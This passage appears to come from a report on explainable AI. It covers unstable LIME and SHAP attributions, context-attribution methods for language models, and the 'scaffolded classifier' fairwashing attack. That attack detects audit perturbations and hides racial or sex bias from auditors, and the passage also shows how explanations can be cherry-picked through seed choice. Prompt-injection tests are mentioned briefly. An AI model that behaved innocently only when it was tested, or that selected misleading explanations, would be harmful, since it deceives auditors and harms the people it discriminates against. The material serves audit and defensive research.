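Disagreement was generally greater on a data set of German loan applicants, which had 20 features, and greater still on text. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

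LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed more closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and 95% of their top patches in common. But there were probably few patches to rank, since both methods' explanations stabilized after about 50 perturbed images. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient-based methods that ranked individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including what it means for a feature to be absent, what the method compares the input with, and which neighbourhood counts as local. They argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. This is true when both methods work as intended, but a badly fitting surrogate or too few samples can make an explanation wrong regardless of which properties one prefers.

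Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are accurate either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. An auditor who sees two methods agree should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model to produce that agreement.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

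Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions and said how much the two agreed and which one they would rely on. In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked examples with different levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't show how common disagreement is.

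When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was on offer and a method called Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. They gave three main kinds of reason:

- One method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables (23%).

Intuition is a particularly poor basis for choosing between explanations in an audit. An auditor who expects a model to rely on criminal history would choose whichever explanation ranks criminal history first, even if the model relies on race.

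The study's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners either resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them. It comes from the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear answer, and two suggested measuring fidelity. This is too few people for a reliable percentage, but the interviews also suggest that the problem is common.

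### What greater stability costs

The simplest way to reduce random variation is to use more perturbed inputs, but computing time grows in proportion to their number. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) timed LIME on the Inception V3 image classifier. An application that needed an explanation within 20 seconds could use only about 100 perturbed inputs, and three runs of that size gave noticeably different explanations.

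S-LIME chooses the number of copies automatically. Each time Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and tests whether a fresh sample would probably put them in the same order. If the result is too uncertain, it increases the number of copies from n to n′ and starts again:

n′ = n · (Z_required / Z_observed)²

Z_observed is the test score, and Z_required is the score needed for the chosen confidence level (1.64 for a 5% error rate). If 1,000 copies give a score of 0.84, S-LIME increases the number of copies to about 3,800.

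With a limit of 10,000 copies, S-LIME chose the same top four features for the breast-cancer prediction in all 20 runs. For the sepsis model, Zhou and colleagues raised the limit to 100,000, a hundred times what LIME had used, and a little variation remained. The limit is necessary because S-LIME might never be able to separate two equally important features. A ranked list would still place one above the other, even though they are tied.

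Stability indices measure how much explanations vary between repeated runs, but they do not reduce that variation. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* and tested them on a model of loan defaults built from Italian financial data. Both compare every pair of explanations from the repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index is the share of pairs in which the two 95% confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap, averaged over the features.

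Calculating both indices from ten runs took about 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. The second index is lenient because it counts any overlap between intervals as agreement. Attributions of +0.15 and −0.05, each with a margin of 0.12, would count as consistent although they have opposite signs.

Another remedy is a wider kernel. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) found in a simple example with one feature that widening the kernel made LIME's explanations more stable but lowered the surrogate's R². Its method lets the user set a minimum R², such as 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that meets it. The paper also recommends dropping the penalty on large attributions, because it is usually meant to handle noisy data, and a model's answers to queries contain no noise.

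Bayesian versions of LIME combine the new samples with an earlier estimate, called a *prior*. In the simplest case, BayLIME's attribution is a weighted average:

(λ · prior + m · new estimate) / (λ + m)

Here λ is the number of samples the prior counts for, and m is the effective number of new samples. Suppose the prior for debt is 0.30 and counts for 300 samples, while two runs with 100 effective samples each give 0.00 and 0.20. BayLIME's estimates are 0.225 and 0.275, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05 whether or not 0.30 was a good estimate. Without an informative prior, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME in the tests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", so it matters who supplies the prior in an audit.

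Slack and colleagues separately developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which instead report how uncertain each attribution is. Zhao and colleagues note that this approach also uses the uncertainty intervals to decide how many samples to draw. A user can see from the intervals when two features are too close to rank, but the intervals still depend on the chosen kernel and how the method alters the input.

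Tan and colleagues address this by sampling from the weighted distribution. They draw close copies more often, then weight all copies equally. With enough copies, this method gives the same explanation as LIME. In their tests, explanations became stable with 200 to 400 copies, and the method needs no more queries per copy than LIME.

But at narrow widths, this stability can arise because the runs haven't tested any patches. By their formula, each patch stays in place with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the width. At a width of 0.25, the method would remove a given patch about once in nine million copies. A run with 400 copies of a 20-patch picture would then almost certainly contain only the original, so the runs would agree. At a width of 1, the method would remove about 27% of the patches in each copy, which is enough to learn something.

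A method called DLIME fits the surrogate to real training examples near the input instead of randomly altered copies of it, so repeated runs give the same explanation. Visani and colleagues point out that the surrogate may fit poorly where there are few such examples. The method also requires the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Fixed seeds and convenient runs

Fixing the seed takes no extra effort and makes an explanation repeatable, so an auditor can check that a reported explanation came from the stated model and settings. But it doesn't reduce sampling error, because it repeats the same random draw. In the breast-cancer test, 5 of the 20 runs ranked a different feature first from the other 15. Anyone who fixed the seed from one of those 5 runs would see that feature first every time and might never learn that most seeds put another feature first.

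Someone who can rerun LIME can also choose which run to show. For the breast-cancer prediction, a person who preferred the top feature that appeared less often would need about four runs on average to get it.

The same approach could hide a protected attribute. Suppose LIME lists five features for a refused loan, and sex is among them in 90% of runs. A lender that tries 20 seeds has an 88% chance of finding at least one explanation that omits sex. The lender can then fix that seed and submit an explanation that anyone can reproduce. It doesn't have to change the model or any other setting. An auditor who ran LIME with 20 different seeds would expect sex to appear in about 18 of the explanations.

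## Do these methods work on large language models?

A large language model writes text in response to a prompt, which may include a question and a *context*, such as a news article or search results. Researchers have adapted LIME and SHAP to show which parts of the context an answer depended on. When the features are sentences, a simple surrogate can do this fairly well with a few dozen queries to the model. Finding groups of words that jointly affect the answer takes thousands of queries. None of these methods explains the steps the model took to reach its answer.

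### Turning an answer into a number

LIME and SHAP need a numerical output, but a language model produces text. The usual solution is to keep the original answer fixed and measure how likely the model is to write it when part of the context is removed. A language model writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so researchers usually use the logarithm, called the *log-probability*, which is −1.02 in this example.

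Scoring a fixed answer also avoids a source of randomness. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that a value function based on newly generated answers is therefore also random. Storing the output for each coalition and reusing it restores the standard properties of Shapley values. As with a fixed seed, however, generating the outputs again without the stored copies could give different Shapley values.

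An auditor may not have access to a closed model's probabilities. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses a set of yes-or-no reading questions to examine whether the auditor could explain an open model instead. Every pair of models agreed less on attributions than on predictions. The agreement score for attributions was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for words, so an explanation of one model is weak evidence about another.

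### ContextCite step by step

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that closely resembles LIME. It explains one statement in an answer as follows:

1. Split the context into pieces, usually sentences.
2. Make copies of the context, giving each sentence a 50% chance of deletion in each copy.
3. For each copy, calculate the probability p that the model would write the original statement, given the question and the answer up to that point.
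4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Fit a linear surrogate to the log-odds with Lasso, which sets many of the weights to zero. The weights are the attributions.

Log-odds suit a linear surrogate because they have no upper or lower limit. Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.95, and two sentences each have a weight of 2. Deleting one sentence lowers the probability by 0.23, to 0.72, and deleting the other as well lowers it by a further 0.46, to 0.26. Each deletion lowers the log-odds by 2.

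ContextCite weights every copy equally because it has no proximity kernel. Its attributions therefore measure how much a sentence matters when about half of the others are missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that equal weighting identified more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP's weights did, especially with few copies.

In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 copies to determine 98 weights and a constant. Lasso can work with fewer because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. In theory, the number of copies needed grows in proportion to k · log(d), where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total number. A much longer context therefore requires few extra copies if the answer still depends on the same few sentences.

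Even so, explaining an answer with 32 copies takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it. The queries can run in parallel, and the same queries can be reused for every statement in the answer.

### Testing ContextCite

The main evaluation used two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets. The contexts averaged 32 sentences for news summaries, 42 for questions that require combining several documents, and 166 for questions about a Wikipedia article. A deletion test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and recorded the fall in log-probability. A second measure used rank correlation to compare the attributions' predictions for random deletions with the actual effects. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the same two measures, so they are still in use.

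With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative. One alternative was to delete one sentence at a time, which takes about 166 queries for an average Wikipedia article. Another used the model's *attention weights*, internal numbers that control how much each token draws on the others. Attention weights worked almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also did better than the alternatives in a smaller test on the larger Llama-3-70B.

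When the features were words instead of sentences, ContextCite still matched or beat the alternatives, but its rank correlation was lower. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, or that words may depend on one another too strongly for a linear surrogate to capture.

Planted text provides a more direct check, because the researchers know what caused the answer. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides an instruction in a document, and the model follows it. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest attribution in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-generated ones. An instruction that takes over the whole answer is easy to identify, though, and one of the misses was an attack that changed only a detail.

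### A fact stated five times

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a linear surrogate to struggle when many sentences contain the same information. Suppose five sentences each state the fact needed for an answer, and the answer's log-odds fall by 4 only when all five are missing. Deleting only one leaves the log-odds unchanged, so a method that deletes one sentence at a time gives each an attribution of 0.

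In ContextCite's copies, each of these sentences matters only when the other four are missing, which happens one time in 16. Its attribution would be about 4/16, or 0.25, before Lasso shrinks it. Only one copy in 32 would lack all five sentences, so a run with 32 copies could easily miss the effect. Shapley values would divide the 4 equally and give each sentence 0.8.

A reader who saw only tiny attributions might conclude that the model ignored the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few copies and checking how well the surrogate predicts them.

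### Words that work together

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, point out that additive explanations treat "never fails to impress" much as LIME treated "not bad", giving positive attributions to both "never" and "fails". Their method, SPEX, fits a surrogate with a term for each important group of words:

g = Σ F(k) · (−1)^(number of masked words in group k)

F(k) is the coefficient for group k. Masking a word means replacing it with a placeholder, and each masked word in a group flips the sign of the group's contribution. The pair "never" and "fails" therefore contributes the same amount when both words are masked as when neither is, and the negative of that amount when only one is masked.

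A text of 100 words contains about 75 million groups of five words, too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter. It chooses which words to mask using an *error-correcting code*, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal. An important group changes the model's outputs in a distinctive pattern, and a decoding algorithm uses that pattern to identify the words in the group.

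SPEX can handle about 1,000 features. Kang and colleagues report that on long inputs it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than additive methods. In one 128-sentence example, the group of three sentences that SPEX identified as most important was the same three that human annotators had marked as necessary to answer the question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that the annotations listed sentences without describing how they combine. The annotations therefore support SPEX's choice of sentences more than its account of how the sentences work together.

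The main drawback is the number of queries required. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, put it at about 20,000 for 100 features. They noticed that important groups of features are usually built from smaller important groups. When they removed one member from a leading group, the remaining group was also a leading one more than 80% of the time. Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's output on masked copies of the input, then extracts the important groups from the trees.

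ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries, and 15% to 25% more faithful than an additive surrogate fitted with Lasso. It used between 2 and 8 times n · log₂(n) queries for n features, or 4,096 to 16,384 queries for a 256-word film review. The experiments covered only 20 reviews and 50 examples from each of the other data sets, and used fairly small models. Butler and colleagues warn that the trees do worse when important groups don't contain smaller important ones, and that people find groups harder to read than single attributions.

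In the SPEX experiments, SHAP's R² was below 0, which is worse than a constant prediction. But those tests masked words at random, so about half were missing from a typical input. This put SHAP at a disadvantage because it gives more weight to nearly complete and nearly empty inputs. The result still shows that SHAP values poorly predict how a model's output changes when many words are removed at once.

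*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of ProxySPEX, which describes the trees rather than the language model they imitate. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, calculates the trees' Shapley interactions exactly and can then add an estimate of what the trees missed. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets, including text, images and tables, and it worked with more than 1,000 features.

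The added estimate can make results worse when there are many features. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the largest group size. For groups of up to three words in a 100-word text, that means far more than 10,000 queries.

### Shapley values for documents and tokens

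Shapley values are easier to compute when the features are whole documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Kernel SHAP to divide credit among retrieved documents, with about ten queries per document. Twenty documents therefore take about 200 queries, compared with about a million to test every combination of documents. The approximation is much less accurate with few queries.

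Other methods reduce the computation by changing what they measure. *MaxShapley* (2025) scores how well each document supports each key point, then calculates Shapley values from those scores without testing any subsets of documents. It used less than 6% of the tokens of a full calculation, and the documents it chose closely matched human annotations (Jaccard index above 0.85). But its values describe which documents support the answer, and these may not be the documents the model relied on.

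*TokenShapley* (2025) calculates exact values for individual tokens using a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up similar stretches of text. The values are exact for that model, so they explain the language model only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

Very long documents need a different approach. *Focus-LIME* (2026) tested explanations of GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 on long legal contracts, and the original LIME scored 0 on a deletion test for both models. Focus-LIME first uses a cheaper model to discard irrelevant text, then queries the target model only about the rest. It scored between 0.47 and 0.52, almost as high as when the target model did both steps.

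The newest method estimates the effect of deleting each piece of a prompt separately. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of model evaluations needn't grow with the length of the prompt if the model's output changes smoothly enough as pieces fade out. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. The method needs the model's gradients and control over its attention, so an auditor who can only send queries can't use it. The paper's only experiment used a very small model and one prompt with 12 passages, and Liaw and colleagues say testing each passage directly might have been faster.

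### Text with pieces missing

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a context that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. "He" refers to Charlie, but deleting the sentence about Charlie makes it refer to John. A change in the model's answer could then come from the new, false statement about John rather than from the loss of information about Charlie.

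A placeholder marks where words were removed, but a text with half its words masked is unlike the text the model was trained on. *Noiser* (2025) avoids gaps by adding a limited amount of noise to the input. It outperformed existing methods across three tasks and six language models. However, a model's response to a small disturbance doesn't necessarily show how it would respond if the text were absent.

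*Compared to What?* (2026) raises the more general problem that a language model's output may change after any edit to its prompt, even one that preserves the meaning. The paper proposes comparing the effect of the edit of interest with the effect of a meaning-preserving edit. If deleting a sentence lowers the log-probability of an answer by 0.5, but rewording an irrelevant sentence lowers it by 0.4, the deletion is weak evidence that the answer depended on the deleted sentence.

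### Dependence, support and reasoning

If the surrogate fits well, a high attribution means that removing that piece of text tended to make the original answer less likely. The text may still not support the answer, because the model could have misread it. ContextCite can help trace such errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when they showed it only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the whole context.

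Conversely, a sentence that supports the answer can get an attribution near zero. Llama-3-8B correctly answered that the politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party of Australia, but the highest attribution was only 0.04. A passage that mentioned "Askin and the Liberals" got zero. The model may have learned the fact in training, or the article may have repeated it so often that no single sentence mattered, but the attributions don't show which.

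ContextCite can also miss the source of a statement that depends on an earlier part of the answer. For example, if a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that the person is 34, ContextCite keeps the first statement in place when it explains the second, so it may find no source in the context. The same should happen when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a conclusion. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this in conversations with AI agents by tracing a statement to earlier text, then tracing that text in turn. This improved ContextCite's results on every measure for all four models tested.

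None of these methods shows how the model processed the text internally. *Tokengeist* notes that a high ContextCite score doesn't mean that the model attended to the source. Butler and colleagues likewise distinguish which combinations of inputs matter from how the model computes with them.

Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about a runaway trolley that was heading away from five people, so there was no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", made the correct answer less likely. They suggest that the model may have learned the familiar version of the puzzle too closely. The attribution fits that explanation, but it would also fit if the model had misread the trolley's direction.

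## How was a biased classifier made to look innocent to LIME and SHAP?

Slack and colleagues hid the bias of their classifiers from LIME and SHAP by using one rule for real inputs and another for the perturbed inputs that these methods create. Making an unfair model look fair with a misleading explanation is called *fairwashing*. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) ranks this vulnerability among the most significant findings in its field.

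### The deployer and the auditor

In the experiment's scenario, an organisation wants to use a discriminatory classifier for decisions about parole, bail or credit. It has to let customers and regulators query the classifier, but they can only send inputs and read outputs. They may run LIME or SHAP before approving the classifier, and will probably reject it if they find bias. The organisation has a sample of real records and wants a classifier that discriminates against real people but passes the check.

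Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish adversarial situations like this one from cooperative ones. The developers who found that their newsgroup classifier relied on the words "Posting" and "Host" wanted to know about the fault. A bank that has refused a loan has no interest in giving an accurate explanation, because the applicant could use it to contest the refusal. Bordt and colleagues argue that most requests for explanations arise in adversarial situations.

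### Two rules in one classifier

A classifier can use the visible difference between real and perturbed inputs to decide how to respond. The *scaffolded classifier*, e, has two cases:

- e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data
- e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased classifier that the deployer wants to use, and ψ is an innocent one that ignores the protected attribute.

Suppose a bank's classifier has a biased rule that refuses every woman and an innocent rule that refuses anyone whose loan instalments would take up too much of their income. A woman applies, and the classifier refuses her because of her sex. An auditor then uses LIME to explain the refusal, with 5,000 perturbed copies of her application. If the classifier detects that nearly all the copies are artificial, it applies the innocent rule to them. Their outputs then depend on the instalments and not on sex, so LIME's regression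 gives instalments a large attribution and sex an attribution of about zero.

LIME's R² may still be high, because it measures the fit to outputs from a rule that the bank doesn't apply to real applicants.

The classifier detects altered inputs, whoever sends them, so an auditor who submits ordinary applications will mostly get the same biased decisions as everyone else. The 2026 survey describes it less exactly, as identifying queries that come from an auditor.

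### Three data sets and an extreme bias

Slack and colleagues tested the idea on three public data sets:

- COMPAS is the set of 6,172 Florida defendants described earlier, 51.4% of them African American. The biased classifier rated every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk.
- Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities, so each row is a place rather than a person. The protected attribute is the percentage of white residents, which ranges from 2.68% to 99.63%, and the classifier predicts whether violent crime is above the median.
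- German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, 69% of them men. The biased classifier used only sex to separate good customers from bad ones.

These classifiers are as discriminatory as possible, with a demographic parity ratio of 0. Before the scaffolding was added, LIME and SHAP correctly ranked the protected attribute first.

The innocent rule based its decisions on a decoy instead of the sensitive feature. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the decoy was an invented feature with no relation to race or, in a second version, two such features. An auditor would surely question a court system that based its decisions on a meaningless number, so these tests show only that race can disappear from an explanation. The German Credit test is more realistic because its decoy, the loan instalment rate as a percentage of income, was already in the data, and a lender could plausibly defend using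 it.

### What LIME and SHAP reported

The researchers set aside a tenth of each data set for testing and recorded which feature each method ranked first. The table shows how often the scaffolding worked. It counted as working on LIME when the decoy ranked first, and on SHAP when the protected attribute no longer did.

| Data set | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
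| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

When there were two decoys, LIME ranked them first and second in nearly every case. Race came third about as often as any other feature, so even a reader who looked at the top three would have had no particular reason to suspect that the classifier relied on it.

LIME's attributions for one COMPAS defendant show how complete the change could be:

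| Feature | Biased classifier | Scaffolded classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.42 | 0.0 |
| Decoy | 0.0 | 0.42 |
| Average of the other features | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The decoy's attribution is exactly as large as race's was before. In a similar example for SHAP, race became much less prominent but did not disappear.

The paper's introduction claims that LIME and SHAP did not flag the protected attribute as important for any test case, but the SHAP results contradict this. With one decoy, SHAP still ranked race first for 16% of COMPAS defendants. An auditor who checked the explanation for only one defendant would probably not see race ranked first, but checking ten defendants chosen at random would give a more than 80% chance of seeing it at least once.

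### Why SHAP was harder to deceive

Slack and colleagues say SHAP was harder to fool because of local accuracy, the requirement that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its average output. Together, the attributions therefore have to reflect the biased decision on the real input. In LIME's regression, the real input is only one among thousands, and the surrogate doesn't have to match the model's output for it.

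To see what happens to that total in the loan example, suppose the application has seven features and an output of 1 means refusal. The biased rule gives the woman a 1, while the innocent rule would give her a 0 because her instalments are low. Half of the past applicants in the background data are women, and half have high instalments, so the average output is 0.5 under either rule. Suppose also that the classifier recognises every artificial combination of features.

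SHAP's attributions must add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The innocent rule alone would give instalments −0.5 and every other feature 0, which leaves 1 to be attributed. That 1 appears only when the last feature is added and the application becomes entirely real. Each of the seven features is equally likely to be last, so each gets a seventh of it, or 0.14. Instalments end up with −0.36, while sex and the five other features get +0.14 each. SHAP therefore spreads the effect of the biased decision evenly over all the features, including those that had nothing to do with it.

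If the innocent rule instead depends on two decoys that are uninformative separately, they split the −0.5. Each then gets −0.25 + 0.14 = −0.11, which is smaller in size than the +0.14 for sex. Sex then ties with four harmless features for first place. This could help explain why two decoys worked less well against SHAP than one.

Local accuracy can't be the whole reason, though, because in this example it never makes sex stand out from the harmless features. Sex stands out when the classifier misclassifies some perturbed inputs as real and applies the biased rule to them. This happens more easily with SHAP, whose perturbed inputs keep some of the applicant's own values and take the rest from the background data. In this experiment, LIME added random noise to the values, which can turn two previous offences into an unrealistic 2.4.

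Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) repeated the experiment in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*. Their scaffolded classifiers told real inputs from LIME's perturbed inputs with 99% accuracy on all three data sets. Accuracy was lower for SHAP's perturbed inputs, at 82% on COMPAS, 71% on German Credit and 85% on Communities and Crime. These figures weight real and perturbed inputs equally, so guessing would score 50%.

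### What the disguise costs the deployer

A classifier that can't reliably recognise real inputs will sometimes apply the innocent rule to real people. Slack and colleagues measured how often the scaffolded classifier made the same decision as the original biased classifier on real test cases. The version built to fool LIME agreed on 100% of cases in all three data sets. The version built to fool SHAP agreed on 91% of COMPAS cases, 80% of German Credit cases and 75% of Communities and Crime cases.

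These figures understate how often the innocent rule takes over, because the two rules sometimes reach the same decision by chance. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) counted the cases directly in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*. On COMPAS with one decoy, the classifier built to fool LIME applied the biased rule to 98% of real defendants, and the one built to fool SHAP applied it to 80%. A deployer who wants to fool SHAP therefore has to apply the biased rule to fewer people.

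The remaining bias would still be easy to see in the outcomes. If the 9% of COMPAS decisions that changed were spread evenly over both groups, 9% of African American defendants and 91% of the others would be rated low-risk, a demographic parity ratio of about 0.10. Even with 75% agreement, the rates would be 25% and 75%, and the ratio of 0.33 would still be more unequal than the 0.5 in the earlier bank example.

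### How good the recognition has to be

Slack and colleagues also varied how well the scaffolded classifiers recognised perturbed COMPAS records. They measured this with the *F1 score*, which is 1 for perfect recognition and falls when the classifier misses perturbed records or mistakes real ones for perturbed ones. When recognition was poor, both LIME and SHAP ranked race first, so the deception failed.

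The two methods responded differently as recognition improved. LIME's explanations changed later, but once the F1 score passed about 0.8, race rarely ranked first. SHAP's began to change at about 0.45, but gradually, and only very accurate recognition hid race completely. Neither method is therefore safer in every case, since weaker recognition can sometimes mislead SHAP, but misleading it almost every time takes more accurate recognition than misleading LIME does.

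The deployer also has to anticipate which method will be used. Classifiers built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had varying success against LIME. An auditor who keeps the choice of method secret therefore has some advantage, unless the deployer supplies the explanations and so already knows the method.

Changing a method's ordinary settings helped the auditor much less. LIME's explanations of COMPAS cases were just as misleading with kernel widths from a fifth of the default to about a quarter above it, or when LIME measured distance differently. SHAP's were equally misleading with somewhat more or fewer background examples, and even more so when every background value was zero. An auditor who gets the same innocent explanation under several settings may only be measuring the innocent rule each time.

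The researchers tested LIME with quartile binning turned off, although the software uses it by default for tables. The reported percentages therefore don't measure how well the scaffolding works against the default version. That version may well have the same weakness, because it also draws each column separately, which creates unrealistic combinations.

### When a quality score prefers the false explanation

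Scores meant to measure an explanation's quality can fail for the same reason. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) recreated ten scaffolded classifiers on the same three data sets. They compared true explanations, which named the protected attribute as the most important feature, with false ones that named a decoy.

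One common way to score an explanation is to alter the feature it ranks first and measure how much the classifier's output changes. A deletion test is similar but removes the feature. For the German Credit classifier built to fool LIME, the false explanation scored 0.148 and the true one 0.032. Altering the decoy feature had a larger effect because the classifier applied its innocent rule to the altered applications.

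This score failed to rate the true explanation higher for three of the ten classifiers. A second score, which alters the features that an explanation ranks as unimportant, failed for seven. Together they were wrong half the time, so an auditor could have done as well by guessing. The researchers' own score, which uses only real records, rated the true explanation higher every time.

### Repeating the experiment

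Several groups have repeated the experiment, and the main finding has held up better than the exact percentages. In the closest replication, *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan repeated the COMPAS experiment as a baseline for a method that combines LIME and SHAP. They describe their results as nearly identical to the original ones. LIME's explanations changed sharply above an F1 score of 0.75, and SHAP's changed gradually from about 0.5. Because they mostly reused the original researchers' code and tested only one of the three data sets, their replication is good evidence that the original calculation was correct but weak evidence that the result would extend to other data or kinds of classifier.

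Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja repeated the experiment on all three data sets and also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling instead of regression. LIME did as badly as before. It never ranked the protected attribute first with one decoy, and with two decoys it did so for 10% of COMPAS defendants and none of the communities. SHAP's results differed more from the original ones. The table shows how often each method still ranked the protected attribute first.

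| Data set | SHAP, Slack and colleagues | SHAP, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja | IME, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one decoy | 16% | 43% | 77% |
| COMPAS, two decoys | 33% | 33% | 94% |
| Communities and Crime, one decoy | 0% | 18% | 8% |
| Communities and Crime, two decoys | 29% | 21% | 57% |
| German Credit, one decoy | 15% | 10% | 67% |

SHAP failed to rank the protected attribute first in more than half the cases in every row. But in the second group's results, two decoys didn't consistently work less well than one. On COMPAS, two decoys hid race from SHAP more often than one did, so the original difference may depend on details of the experiment.

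IME usually did much better than SHAP, although both divide credit among features by estimating Shapley values. SHAP's weakness must therefore come at least partly from how it samples its inputs. But IME isn't reliable either, since it ranked race first for only 8% of communities when there was one decoy.

Carmichael and Scheirer also found that the version built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased classifier on 91% to 93% of COMPAS cases and 83% of German Credit cases, close to the original figures. On Communities and Crime, however, agreement was 97% to 99%, compared with 75% in the original experiment. A deployer may therefore be able to hide bias from SHAP while changing far fewer of the biased classifier's decisions than the original experiment suggested, at least on some data.

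### A clean explanation is not proof of a clean model

A classifier can be biased even if LIME or SHAP gives a protected attribute little or no weight. One counterexample is enough to prove this, so it doesn't matter that the classifiers were artificial or that the deception sometimes failed. Yet according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires*, organisations now widely treat the output of interpretability tools as evidence that their AI systems behave responsibly.

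Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that even an honest SHAP explanation reveals little about a decision tree unless the auditor already knows that the tree is shallow.

All of these studies used public data and classifiers that the researchers built themselves, so they don't show that any company has deployed a scaffolded classifier. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compare the technique to "dieselgate", the scandal in which Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. That case makes a similar deception of AI auditors plausible, but it isn't evidence that one has happened. A deployer would risk someone finding the second rule, since, as Bordt and colleagues note, a code review could in principle reveal some explicit manipulations.

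An auditor could ignore the explanations and, as Bordt and colleagues suggest, calculate demographic parity on an independent set of records. The discriminatory classifiers in this experiment would fail that test immediately.

A manipulated explanation could do more harm when the bias is less extreme. If a bank refused every woman and approved every man, nobody would believe that it based its decisions on instalments. If it approved women only somewhat less often, it could admit the difference and offer the explanation as evidence that the reason was lawful. Such evidence would be especially useful to a lender under the revised Regulation B, which makes a model's reasons matter more than its approval rates. Slack and colleagues tested only classifiers that relied entirely on the protected attribute, so their results don't show whether a partial bias would be easier or harder to hide.

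## What else can the supplier of an explanation influence?

Building a scaffolded classifier takes effort and leaves evidence in the code. A supplier can also change an explanation in more ordinary ways, several of which leave the model untouched. According to Bordt and colleagues, an unwilling supplier controls the explanation method, its parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and, for methods that need it, the reference data. They argue that this control lets the supplier produce explanations that nobody can contest, even without trying to defeat a particular method.

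*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) separates strategies that change the model or its data from strategies that exploit the explanation step. The difference matters in an audit because an auditor reviewing the code would learn nothing about a carefully chosen background sample.

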